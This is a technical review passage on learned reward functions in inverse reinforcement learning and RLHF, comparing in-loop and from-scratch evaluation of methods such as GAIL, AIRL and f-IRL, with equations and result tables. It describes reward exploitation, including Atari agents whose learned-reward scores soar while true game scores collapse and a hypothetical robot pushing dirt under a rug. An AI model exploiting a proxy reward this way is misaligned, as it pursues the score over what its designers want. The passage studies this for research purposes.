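# Learned rewards exploited when optimized afresh: from inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF reward models

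## Learned rewards and the two ways of testing them

A learned reward function is a rule for scoring an artificial agent's behaviour that is fitted to human demonstrations or judgements rather than written by hand. A rule that works for one agent can fail for the next. In one experiment with Atari video games, an agent learned to play well while researchers were fitting a reward to comparisons of its play. The researchers then stopped updating the reward and trained a new agent on it. In some games, the new agent's score under the learned reward climbed steeply while its actual game score collapsed.

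The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting: for each situation it gives a probability to each possible action. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, and the *return* is the total over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $r$ is

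$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation (the "state") at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. Its policy decides when to switch the heater on, and its reward is 1 at every step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a room that stays in that band for the first three steps and then drifts out of it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

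The *optimizer* is the procedure that changes the policy to raise $J$. It has access only to the numbers that the reward returns, so any behaviour that raises them counts as an improvement, whether or not the designer intended it.

This is harmless for the thermostat, because one line of code captures the goal. That line is much harder to write for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses these examples to motivate learning the reward from people.

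### Rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recordings of an expert doing a task and infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary RL starts from a reward and learns behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) uses this inference of a reward to distinguish IRL from plain imitation, which copies the expert directly. Maximizing the inferred reward is supposed to produce the expert's behaviour.

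The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration whatever, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classes IRL as ill-posed because many rewards can explain the same expert. Methods therefore need some extra principle for choosing. A common one is maximum entropy, which commits to as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. In the formulation of *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), the problem is

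$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{r}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] \;-\; \mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy. The inner maximization looks for the reward under which the expert outscores the current policy by the widest margin. The outer minimization looks for the policy that closes the margin.

In practice an algorithm alternates between training the policy on the current reward and updating the reward. Each update compares the policy's recorded behaviour with the expert's, raising the reward on what the expert does more often and lowering it on what the policy does more often. Many methods nest these steps, running a full round of policy training inside every reward update. Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that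 nesting takes too much computation in large environments, and they propose a single loop. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes the same idea, in which the algorithm improves the policy a little, updates the reward, and repeats.

In either kind of loop, the policy supplies half of the data that shape the reward. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the upward and downward adjustments cancel and the reward stops changing. Its scores for behaviour that neither the expert nor the policy shows then stay as they are.

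### Rewards from comparisons

People can't demonstrate a task that nobody can perform, such as steering a many-jointed robot with a very non-human body. They can often still tell which of two attempts is better, and preference learning uses that judgement. Christiano and colleagues built a loop of three processes that run at the same time. In the first, an RL algorithm trains the policy on the current reward. In the second, a person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks the better clip in each pair. The third process fits the reward, which is a neural network, to all the comparisons collected so far.

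*Refitting* a reward means updating it on the current policy's outputs during training. A *co-adapted reward* is one that has been refitted many times, each time on the outputs of a policy that was training on it.

The step from comparisons to numbers uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. If the rewards in clip A add up to $R_A$ and those in clip B to $R_B$, then

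$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Suppose the current reward gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.88. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.13 and the reward hardly changes. If the person chooses B, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers A's total and raises B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

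The formula uses only the gap between the two totals, so totals of 103 and 101 give the same 0.88. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescale theirs to an average of zero before training on it. The more important limit for anyone reusing the reward is that a comparison constrains it only on the two clips compared and on whatever the network treats as similar. For behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons, the score is the network's extrapolation.

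### The language model pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies preference learning to language models. The agent's action is now a whole completion $y$ to a prompt $x$. The agent normally receives one reward, for the finished text, and there is no discounting.

Lambert divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model until it follows instructions. The result usually serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which the later training starts and from which they measure how far it has moved. They then collect comparisons between completions and fit a *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with completions in place of clips. Finally they run RL against the reward model,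 with the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts. The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. For one prompt, it is the average of $\ln \pi(y|x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over completions that the new policy writes, measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty.

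The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty does:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two completions are equally likely under the reference policy and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as often. The ratio is the same whether the 0.3 difference reflects something people prefer or a mistake in the reward model.

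A simpler optimizer, *best-of-N* selection, changes no parameters. The reference policy generates N completions to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. N controls the strength of the optimization. At N = 1 the output is an ordinary sample from the reference policy, and at N = 1,000 the procedure selects strongly for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. Sun and van der Schaar point out that for best-of-N the order in which a reward model ranks completions matters more than the size of the scores.

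The learned reward in all of these procedures is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people want. With enough optimization, the proxy can keep rising after true quality has started to fall, a stage called *overoptimization*.

Researchers disagree about how close RLHF is to IRL. Sun and van der Schaar count it as a form of IRL, since both infer an objective from human data. Lambert agrees that the high-level problem is the same but calls the implementation and focus entirely different. For reuse, it matters a good deal whether the reward keeps being updated as the policy trains. In the Atari and robotics loop, the two develop together. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers of language models often run the steps one after another and gather new comparisons only after a stretch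 of policy training. A language model in RLHF therefore spends much of its training against a *frozen reward*, one whose parameters stay fixed while the policy changes, although the policy starts out close to the model whose completions people compared.

### In-loop and from-scratch evaluation

In experiments, researchers judge a learned reward against a *gold reward*, which they treat as the truth. It may be a game's score, a simulator's own reward, or a larger reward model standing in for people. The policies do not train on the gold reward directly, though simulated labellers may use it to decide which clip is better. Outside experiments there is usually no gold reward, and people evaluate the policy by reading or watching what it produces.

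*In-loop evaluation* uses the gold reward to score the behaviour of the *in-loop policy*, the policy trained while the reward was being learned. It requires no further training, because the policy already exists when reward learning ends. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues observe that most earlier work on reward learning used only this test.

In *from-scratch evaluation*, researchers freeze the final reward, use it to train a newly initialized *fresh policy* that played no part in learning it, and score that policy on the gold reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the in-loop policy the "sampler" and the fresh one the "relearner". A *relearning failure* occurs when the fresh policy scores far below the in-loop policy on the gold reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations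 in Atari*, applied this test to the Atari agents described above. In IRL, *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, reports separate scores for the policy trained jointly with the reward and for a newly initialized agent trained on the frozen reward.

A learned reward can pass in-loop evaluation and still fail when a new policy is trained on it from scratch. The in-loop policy trains on successive versions of the reward, $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_K$, and has learned most of its behavior before it reaches $r_K$. In-loop evaluation therefore doesn't test whether $r_K$ alone can train a new policy to behave well.

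The data add to the problem because the reward is reliable, if anywhere, near the behaviour it was fitted to, and the in-loop policy generated much of that behaviour. The *coverage* of those data is how well they represent what a later optimizer will reach. Christiano and colleagues keep old comparisons in the dataset, so their reward is still fitted to some of the policy's early behaviour. The maximum-entropy IRL objective compares the expert only with the current policy, so unless an algorithm stores older behaviour, nothing in the update preserves the reward's earlier fit to it. In both settings, a fresh policy that starts from a different point or happens to explore differently can reach states the in-loop policy never visited.

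Suppose, for example, that a cleaning robot starts pushing dirt under the rug with its left arm halfway through training, and the learned reward scores this highly. People rate the clips poorly, refitting the reward lowers the score, and the robot stops. The reward may now penalize hiding dirt in general, or only this particular sweep of the left arm. In-loop evaluation cannot distinguish the two, because the robot has stopped in either case. If the penalty covers only the left-arm sweep, a new robot trained on the same reward that happens to favour its right arm will quickly learn to push dirt under the rug with that arm.

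From-scratch evaluation can also mislead, because a fresh policy can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Casper and colleagues warn that any verdict reached by training a policy depends on the RL algorithm, the network, the amount of computation and other settings. The proxy score helps to show whether the optimizer or the reward is at fault. If the proxy stays low along with the gold reward, the optimizer probably never learned to maximize the reward. If the proxy rises while the gold reward falls, as it did for the Atari agents, the optimizer worked and the reward is at fault. The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction, since an in-loop policy may do badly because its training was unstable, even though the reward learned alongside it could train a good policy.

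### Preferences or corrections

The central question is whether a co-adapted reward encodes what people prefer or only a set of corrections that worked for one policy. There is some reason to suspect the latter. Casper and colleagues describe how joint training skews the feedback. The policy produces more of the behaviour that the reward scores too high, so people can see it and mark it down. Behaviour that the reward scores too low disappears from the output, and so from the data. Human attention therefore follows the current policy's mistakes, which may be an efficient way to fix that policy. Whether the corrections add up to a usable description of the task has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between a simulated robot and a large language model.

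McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward function is useful only for training the policy it was learned alongside, it is inaccurate to say the method has learned a reward. In their view it has learned a policy, and the reward function was a helpful tool for doing so. They accept that someone who needs only one policy, used only in its training environment, can safely discard the reward.

The question matters to people who keep using a learned reward. A developer who has paid for comparisons once may want to train a larger model on them, or switch to a new architecture or a stronger RL algorithm. Someone who continues an old run is in a similar position, even with the same policy, because after the last refit the policy moves on to behaviour that no refit has covered. In IRL, reuse is often the purpose of learning the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)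 gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will have to drive on city streets. Zeng and Garcia make the same point about methods that sacrifice the accuracy of the reward to get a good policy sooner, because without an accurate reward nobody can work out the best policy after the environment's dynamics change.

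## What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning leaves in the reward

A reward from IRL can train a new policy only if it still describes the expert's task after learning has stopped. Adversarial methods make that doubtful because their reward is the output of a classifier that compares the expert with the current policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced an influential method of this kind, GAIL, which Ho and Ermon designed to avoid learning a reward. They asked why anyone who only wants to imitate the expert should run a nested IRL loop, which takes a lot of computation and produces a reward rather than a policy. Other researchers have since tried to reuse GAIL's classifier, or modified versions of it, as a reward.

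### How GAIL works

GAIL borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates samples while a second, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish them from real data. In GAIL the policy generates the samples, and the expert's demonstrations are the real data. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
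2. The discriminator takes one gradient step towards classifying state-action pairs by origin. Its output $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high for pairs that resemble the expert's.
3. The algorithm converts this output into a reward, for example $\log D - \log(1-D)$.
4. The policy takes one step that raises its expected reward. A limit on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one keeps the step small.

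(Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round and treat $\log D$ as a cost to minimize. The labelling here is the one that later papers mostly use.)

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a three-dimensional humanoid they matched the expert at every dataset size. These are in-loop scores, and the fourth step kept the policy from coming close to maximizing any one version of the reward.

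### The reward at equilibrium

Let $p_E(x)$ be the frequency with which the expert produces an item $x$, and $p_\pi(x)$ the frequency with which the policy does. In a control task $x$ is a state-action pair. For each $x$, the discriminator's training maximizes

$$p_E(x)\log D(x) + p_\pi(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_E/D = p_\pi/(1-D)$, so the optimal discriminator and the reward that follows from it are

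$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_\pi(x)}, \qquad \log D^* - \log(1-D^*) = \log\frac{p_E(x)}{p_\pi(x)}.$$

Because the current policy is in the denominator, the reward measures how far the policy falls short of the expert's frequency and changes whenever the policy does. Where the two frequencies match, the reward is $\log 1 = 0$.

A task with one step and four possible responses shows what this means for reuse.

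| Response | Expert | Current policy | Discriminator output | Log-ratio reward now | Log-ratio reward at convergence | Maximum-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.92 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −∞ | unconstrained | −∞ |
| D | 0 | 0 | unconstrained | unconstrained | unconstrained | −∞ |

B gets a higher reward than A because the policy underproduces B by a larger factor. A fresh policy that maximizes this reward will always answer B, although the expert prefers A. Response D is a worse problem because neither the expert nor the policy produced it. It therefore appears nowhere in the discriminator's loss, and its score is whatever the network extrapolates. If that score exceeds 0.29, the fresh policy will always answer D, which the expert never does.

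The same rewards work well for the in-loop policy. Suppose its update includes a KL penalty with coefficient 1 that holds the new policy near the current one. By the formula for KL-penalized training in the previous section, the update multiplies each current probability by $e^{r}$. That gives 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 for A, 0.3 × 1.33 = 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which exactly matches the expert. If the same update starts from a policy that gives all four responses equally often, and response D has an extrapolated score of 0, the result is 34% A, 38% B and 28% D. This differs from the expert because the reward corrects the in-loop policy's probabilities and is right only for that policy.

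At convergence, even the correction disappears. A and B both earn 0, so training a fresh policy on this reward would not favor either one. The policy no longer produces C, so no new data maintain the penalty on C. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because it outputs 0.5 for every state and action at the optimum. The data determine that value only for the states and actions that the expert and the policy visit.

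A maximum-entropy reward does not depend on the current policy. In this task it is $\log p_E(x)$ plus any constant. The policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so it reproduces the expert regardless of where its training began. Ho and Ermon proved more generally that if nothing regularizes the reward, entropy-regularized RL on the reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL matches the expert's frequency for every state-action pair. Without the entropy term, the optimizer would answer A every time.

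GAIL learns what the expert prefers but stores it in the policy. For response A, adding the correction to the logarithm of the current probability gives −0.693 + 0.182 = −0.511, which is the maximum-entropy reward. For B, the same sum is −1.204 + 0.288 = −0.916. As training continues, the corrections accumulate in the policy's parameters, while the ideal discriminator reflects only the latest one. So in this case, McKinney and colleagues' conclusion that such a method has learned a policy and not a reward follows from the algebra.

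The equilibrium reward isn't quite flat if the optional entropy bonus in Ho and Ermon's objective has a weight $\lambda$ above zero. In their form of the reward, $-\log(1-D)$ in the labelling used here, it equals $\lambda \log \pi$ plus a constant. They used a weight of 0.001 on one task, reaching for a target, and 0 on all the others. With a weight of 0.001, A would outscore B by about 0.0004, which is probably much smaller than the ordinary errors in a neural network.

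### When the sign of the reward does the work

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formula for turning $D$ into a reward favours certain behaviour whatever the discriminator has learned, so good in-loop behaviour is weak evidence about the discriminator for this reason too. The form $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative. In a task where the episode ends when a robot falls over, any positive reward per step encourages the robot to stay upright. The form $\log D$ is never positive, so it encourages the agent to finish quickly. This helps in some tasks, but in others it leads the agent to end the episode at once.

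Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. A discriminator trained to its optimum on these two routes outputs 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the step back. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, and further loops would earn more.

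Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that a policy's performance is hard to attribute to the reward GAIL learned, because the optimizer can often solve the task as long as the reward is positive. To fix this, they also learn a reward for the end of the episode, which earlier implementations had implicitly set to zero. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, note that in some environments even a constant reward can outperform the reward forms that are always positive or always negative. They chose the log-ratio form for their own GAIL runs because it can be positive or negative.

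### How AIRL separates the reward from the policy

Fu and colleagues set out to recover a reward that people could reuse. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps GAIL's loop but restricts the form of the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}.$$

The algorithm inserts the policy's own probability $\pi(a|s)$ into the discriminator, so the network has to learn only $f$. In the four-response task, the discriminator is optimal when $e^{f}$ equals $p_E$. This makes $f$ −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B, the maximum-entropy values, and they stay the same however the policy changes. The policy trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi$, the learned reward plus an entropy bonus.

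The new form doesn't help with response D, where $f$ is as unconstrained as GAIL's discriminator was.

Fu and colleagues, who built AIRL to produce reusable rewards, described a related problem in an appendix in 2017. IRL rewards commonly explain behaviour only locally, around the current policy, because the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier one. They write that this makes a reward from the end of training difficult to optimize from scratch. To reduce the effect, they changed the discriminator's training data to include policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

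### Potential shaping and state-only rewards

In tasks with more than one step, $f$ has another defect. At the optimum it equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is also the expert's *advantage*, or how much better an action is than what the expert can usually expect from that state. An advantage depends on where actions lead, so if the environment changes, $f$ still rewards the actions that were good in the original one.

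This is an instance of a general ambiguity. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who showed that the optimal policy stays the same if the reward changes to

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't influence. Such a change is called *potential shaping*. Demonstrations from an optimal expert can't reveal which $\Phi$, if any, the learned reward contains.

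Fu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a three-state environment. From S, action *a* leads to A and action *b* leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy keeps choosing *a*. A shaped reward gives these values one step earlier, with +1 for choosing *a* in S, −1 for choosing *b*, and 0 for the return. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in this environment. But if the actions are swapped, so that *a* leads to B, a new policy trained on the shaped reward still chooses *a* and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

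AIRL deals with this by splitting $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The network $g$ depends only on the state, and the second network, $h$, can absorb the shaping. After training, the researcher keeps $g$ and drops $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic, and every pair of states must be linked by a chain in which neighbouring states share a possible predecessor. They also prove, conversely, that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right optimal policy under all possible dynamics.

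The first condition limits what the reward can express. A state-only reward can reward a robot for being at the door, but it cannot penalize the energy spent getting there unless the state includes that energy. The restriction can also reduce in-loop performance. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

### Transfer experiments with AIRL

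Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where taking any action in one particular state gave a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when it could also depend on the action. The researchers then changed the transitions and computed a new policy from each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward was optimal, while the other did only slightly better than acting at random.

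In the second test, an agent had to cross a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, blocking the old route. Only policies trained on state-only AIRL rewards reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards led the agent back to the old path.

For the third, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy. The new policy learned to turn the ant to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It averaged 130.3 over five runs, against 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained on rewards from an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories averaged about −44, and the GAIL policy, moved unchanged to the damaged ant, scored −58.8.

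The ant result is evidence that an adversarially learned reward can train a fresh policy, though only to 41% of what the true reward achieves. The comparison with GAIL is less informative because Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy, not its discriminator. A policy that learned to walk on four working legs would probably fail on two, however good the reward.

### The f-IRL claim and its evidence

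Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) write in *f-IRL* that adversarial imitation methods learn a reward that keeps changing and that, after convergence, "cannot be used for training a new policy from scratch, and is thus discarded". They set out to learn what they call a *stationary* reward, one that leads a policy trained on it from scratch to match the expert.

Their algorithm also uses a discriminator, but to update the reward. In each round it trains a policy by maximum-entropy RL on the current state-only reward, then fits the discriminator to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the policy does. That ratio determines the next change to the reward's parameters, so that states the expert visits more often gain reward. The corrections therefore accumulate in the reward, rather than in the policy as in GAIL. Training a policy thoroughly in each round also helps expose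 errors in the reward. If response D had a mistakenly high score, the policy would start to produce it, and the next update would lower the score.

Ni and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated robots, using demonstrations from a trained expert. They scored the in-loop policies, then trained new policies from scratch on the final rewards. The figures below are fractions of the expert's return when the methods had a single demonstration. The f-IRL rows are averages over three variants of the method, and a dash marks a test they did not run.

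| Method and test | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, in-loop | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, from scratch | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, in-loop | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, from scratch | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-MAX, in-loop | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| f-MAX, from scratch | – | – | – | – |
| AIRL, in-loop | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
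| AIRL, from scratch | – | – | −0.03 | – |

Fresh policies trained on f-IRL rewards reached 0.82 to 1.02 of the expert's return, and the older maximum-entropy method did about as well. On the ant, with both rewards, a policy trained from scratch did better than the in-loop policy, which had trained alongside the reward. In-loop evaluation would have underestimated these rewards, perhaps because the reward kept changing while the in-loop policy trained.

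There is much less evidence for the claim that adversarial rewards fail on reuse. Ni and colleagues did not train fresh policies in these benchmarks on the discriminators from GAIL or f-MAX, adversarial methods that aim only at a policy. The one adversarial reward they did test this way came from AIRL, which they could not get to work even while reward and policy were trained together, despite what they call "tremendous tuning". AIRL's reward trained its own policy to 0.19 of the expert's return and a fresh one to −0.03, so it was probably never any good, and the result is little evidence about whether good adversarial rewards stop working on reuse. Ni and colleagues did look at the discriminators in a simpler task, where a point had to spread its time evenly over a square room. The f-IRL reward rose with distance from the starting corner, as it should. The GAIL and f-MAX discriminators had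 a different pattern, which would not produce an even spread.

They also repeated the damaged-ant test. Policies trained on f-IRL and maximum-entropy rewards scored 141.1 and 145.5, close to AIRL's 130.3 and still less than half of what the true reward gives. (Their table lists −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, which is the maze score from Fu and colleagues' paper. The ant score there is −58.8.)

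Others have also had trouble with AIRL when the policy is trained alongside the reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each algorithm the same tuning budget. On Hopper, AIRL scored 445 and GAIL scored 13, while the demonstrations averaged 1,078 and simply copying the expert's actions scored 1,006.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL and blame its problems largely on how people train the policy. Ni and colleagues had replaced AIRL's original policy optimizer with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that AIRL with SAC imitates well if the policy gets several updates for each discriminator update. But they argue that the learned reward then contains an extra term, the average log-probability of the policy's next action, which ties the reward to the original environment.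 They recommend learning the reward with an optimizer that has no entropy bonus and using SAC only to train the new policy.

Their derivation assumes that the expert was optimal without an entropy bonus while the learner has one. Fu and colleagues' theorem assumes that both have the bonus, so the extra term doesn't arise. The argument is therefore best read as a warning about a mismatch between the expert's objective and the learner's. Either way, we can't tell from AIRL's poor results in 2020 whether adversarial rewards are reusable.

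### Retraining under changed physics

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) tested this more directly in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They learned rewards adversarially from ten demonstrations per robot, adding noise to some of the expert's actions to make the demonstrations more varied. They then trained SAC policies from scratch on those rewards for a million steps in simulators with altered physics. The table gives true returns for robots with perturbed body masses, averaged over five training runs.

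| Reward | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own return | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |
| AIRL | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL with smoothness penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| AIRL with invariance penalty | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| GAIL | −746 | 328 | 1,638 | 886 | 123 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | −67 | 169 | 3 | −177 | 56 |

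The smoothness penalty limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs. The invariance penalty treats the demonstrations as coming from several experts and discourages reliance on features that mark good behaviour for only some of them.

Unmodified adversarial rewards mostly fail here, as Ni and colleagues would predict, but the failure isn't inherent to adversarial training. On Hopper, adding a smoothness penalty raised the return of policies trained on the AIRL reward from 2% of the expert's to 108%. A maximum-entropy objective doesn't guarantee success either. The rewards in the last row are closely related to the maximum-entropy rewards that trained fresh policies so well in Ni and colleagues' experiments, yet fresh policies learned almost nothing from them. The set-ups differ in demonstrations, physics and implementation, so it is hard to say which difference matters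 most.

The invariance penalty made no significant difference to in-loop performance. It helped only when Ovinnikov and colleagues trained new policies, so comparing the rewards by in-loop score would not have shown which was better.

These results have some limits as evidence on relearning. Ovinnikov and colleagues changed the policy and the physics together, so a low score may reflect either change. They also tuned the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and a developer with no gold reward to check against would find that harder to do. Kostrikov and colleagues' warning applies to plain AIRL's high score on Humanoid, where a reward that happens to be positive in most states could by itself train the robot to stay on its feet.

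### What demonstrations from two experts can settle

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to collect more informative demonstrations. One expert determines the reward only up to potential shaping, even with perfect knowledge of that expert's policy. Two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics can narrow it further, because a shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in one environment usually changes it in the other. Earlier theorists derived a condition under which the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough for it to transfer to any dynamics.

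*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition isn't enough when the experts' policies have to be estimated from a finite number of demonstrations. Its counterexample has two states, with a true reward of 1 for being in state 1. In the first expert's environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second expert's environment, one action in one state has a very slight effect, and the condition holds however slight that effect is. But since neither expert has much influence over the next state, both look almost optimal under nearly any state-only reward, including the true reward with its sign reversed. A learner could return that reversed reward, and a new policy trained on it in an environment where actions do matter would avoid state 1.

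They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$ that measures how differently the two environments respond to actions. Suppose that both experts come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward. Then a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, in *any*, dynamics, loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

under the true reward, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the task and the type of entropy bonus. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. The constants are also unfavourable. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a useful guarantee needs a very small $\hat\varepsilon$. For a single expert they prove a weaker result, that the reward transfers to dynamics close enough to the expert's own.

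Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour checked the theory in a grid world where wind pushes the agent off course. They learned a reward from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. They then tested the reward under a south wind, and again with no wind but with the actions relabelled. As the wind got stronger, the two experts' environments differed more and the reward transferred better, as the theorem predicts.

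Two features of this work bear on relearning failures more generally. First, its algorithm returns the average of all the successive rewards rather than the last one, so the result doesn't depend on whatever correction came at the end. Second, its theorem assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. This assumption is reasonable in a small grid world, where it removes the problem of response D because no state can stay out of the data for long. A walking robot has far too many states for the assumption to hold, and a fresh policy that hasn't learned to stand will begin in postures the expert never showed.

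## Rewards learned from comparisons and given to new agents

New agents trained on frozen rewards learned from comparisons have often done badly, even though these rewards should work better when reused than a GAIL discriminator does. The discriminator's output changes with the policy, while a judgement that one clip of play is better than another stays true whatever the policy does next, and stays in the dataset. The main experiments used Atari games, a simulated running robot, small grid worlds, and simulated decision problems such as insulin dosing.

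### Frozen rewards in Atari games

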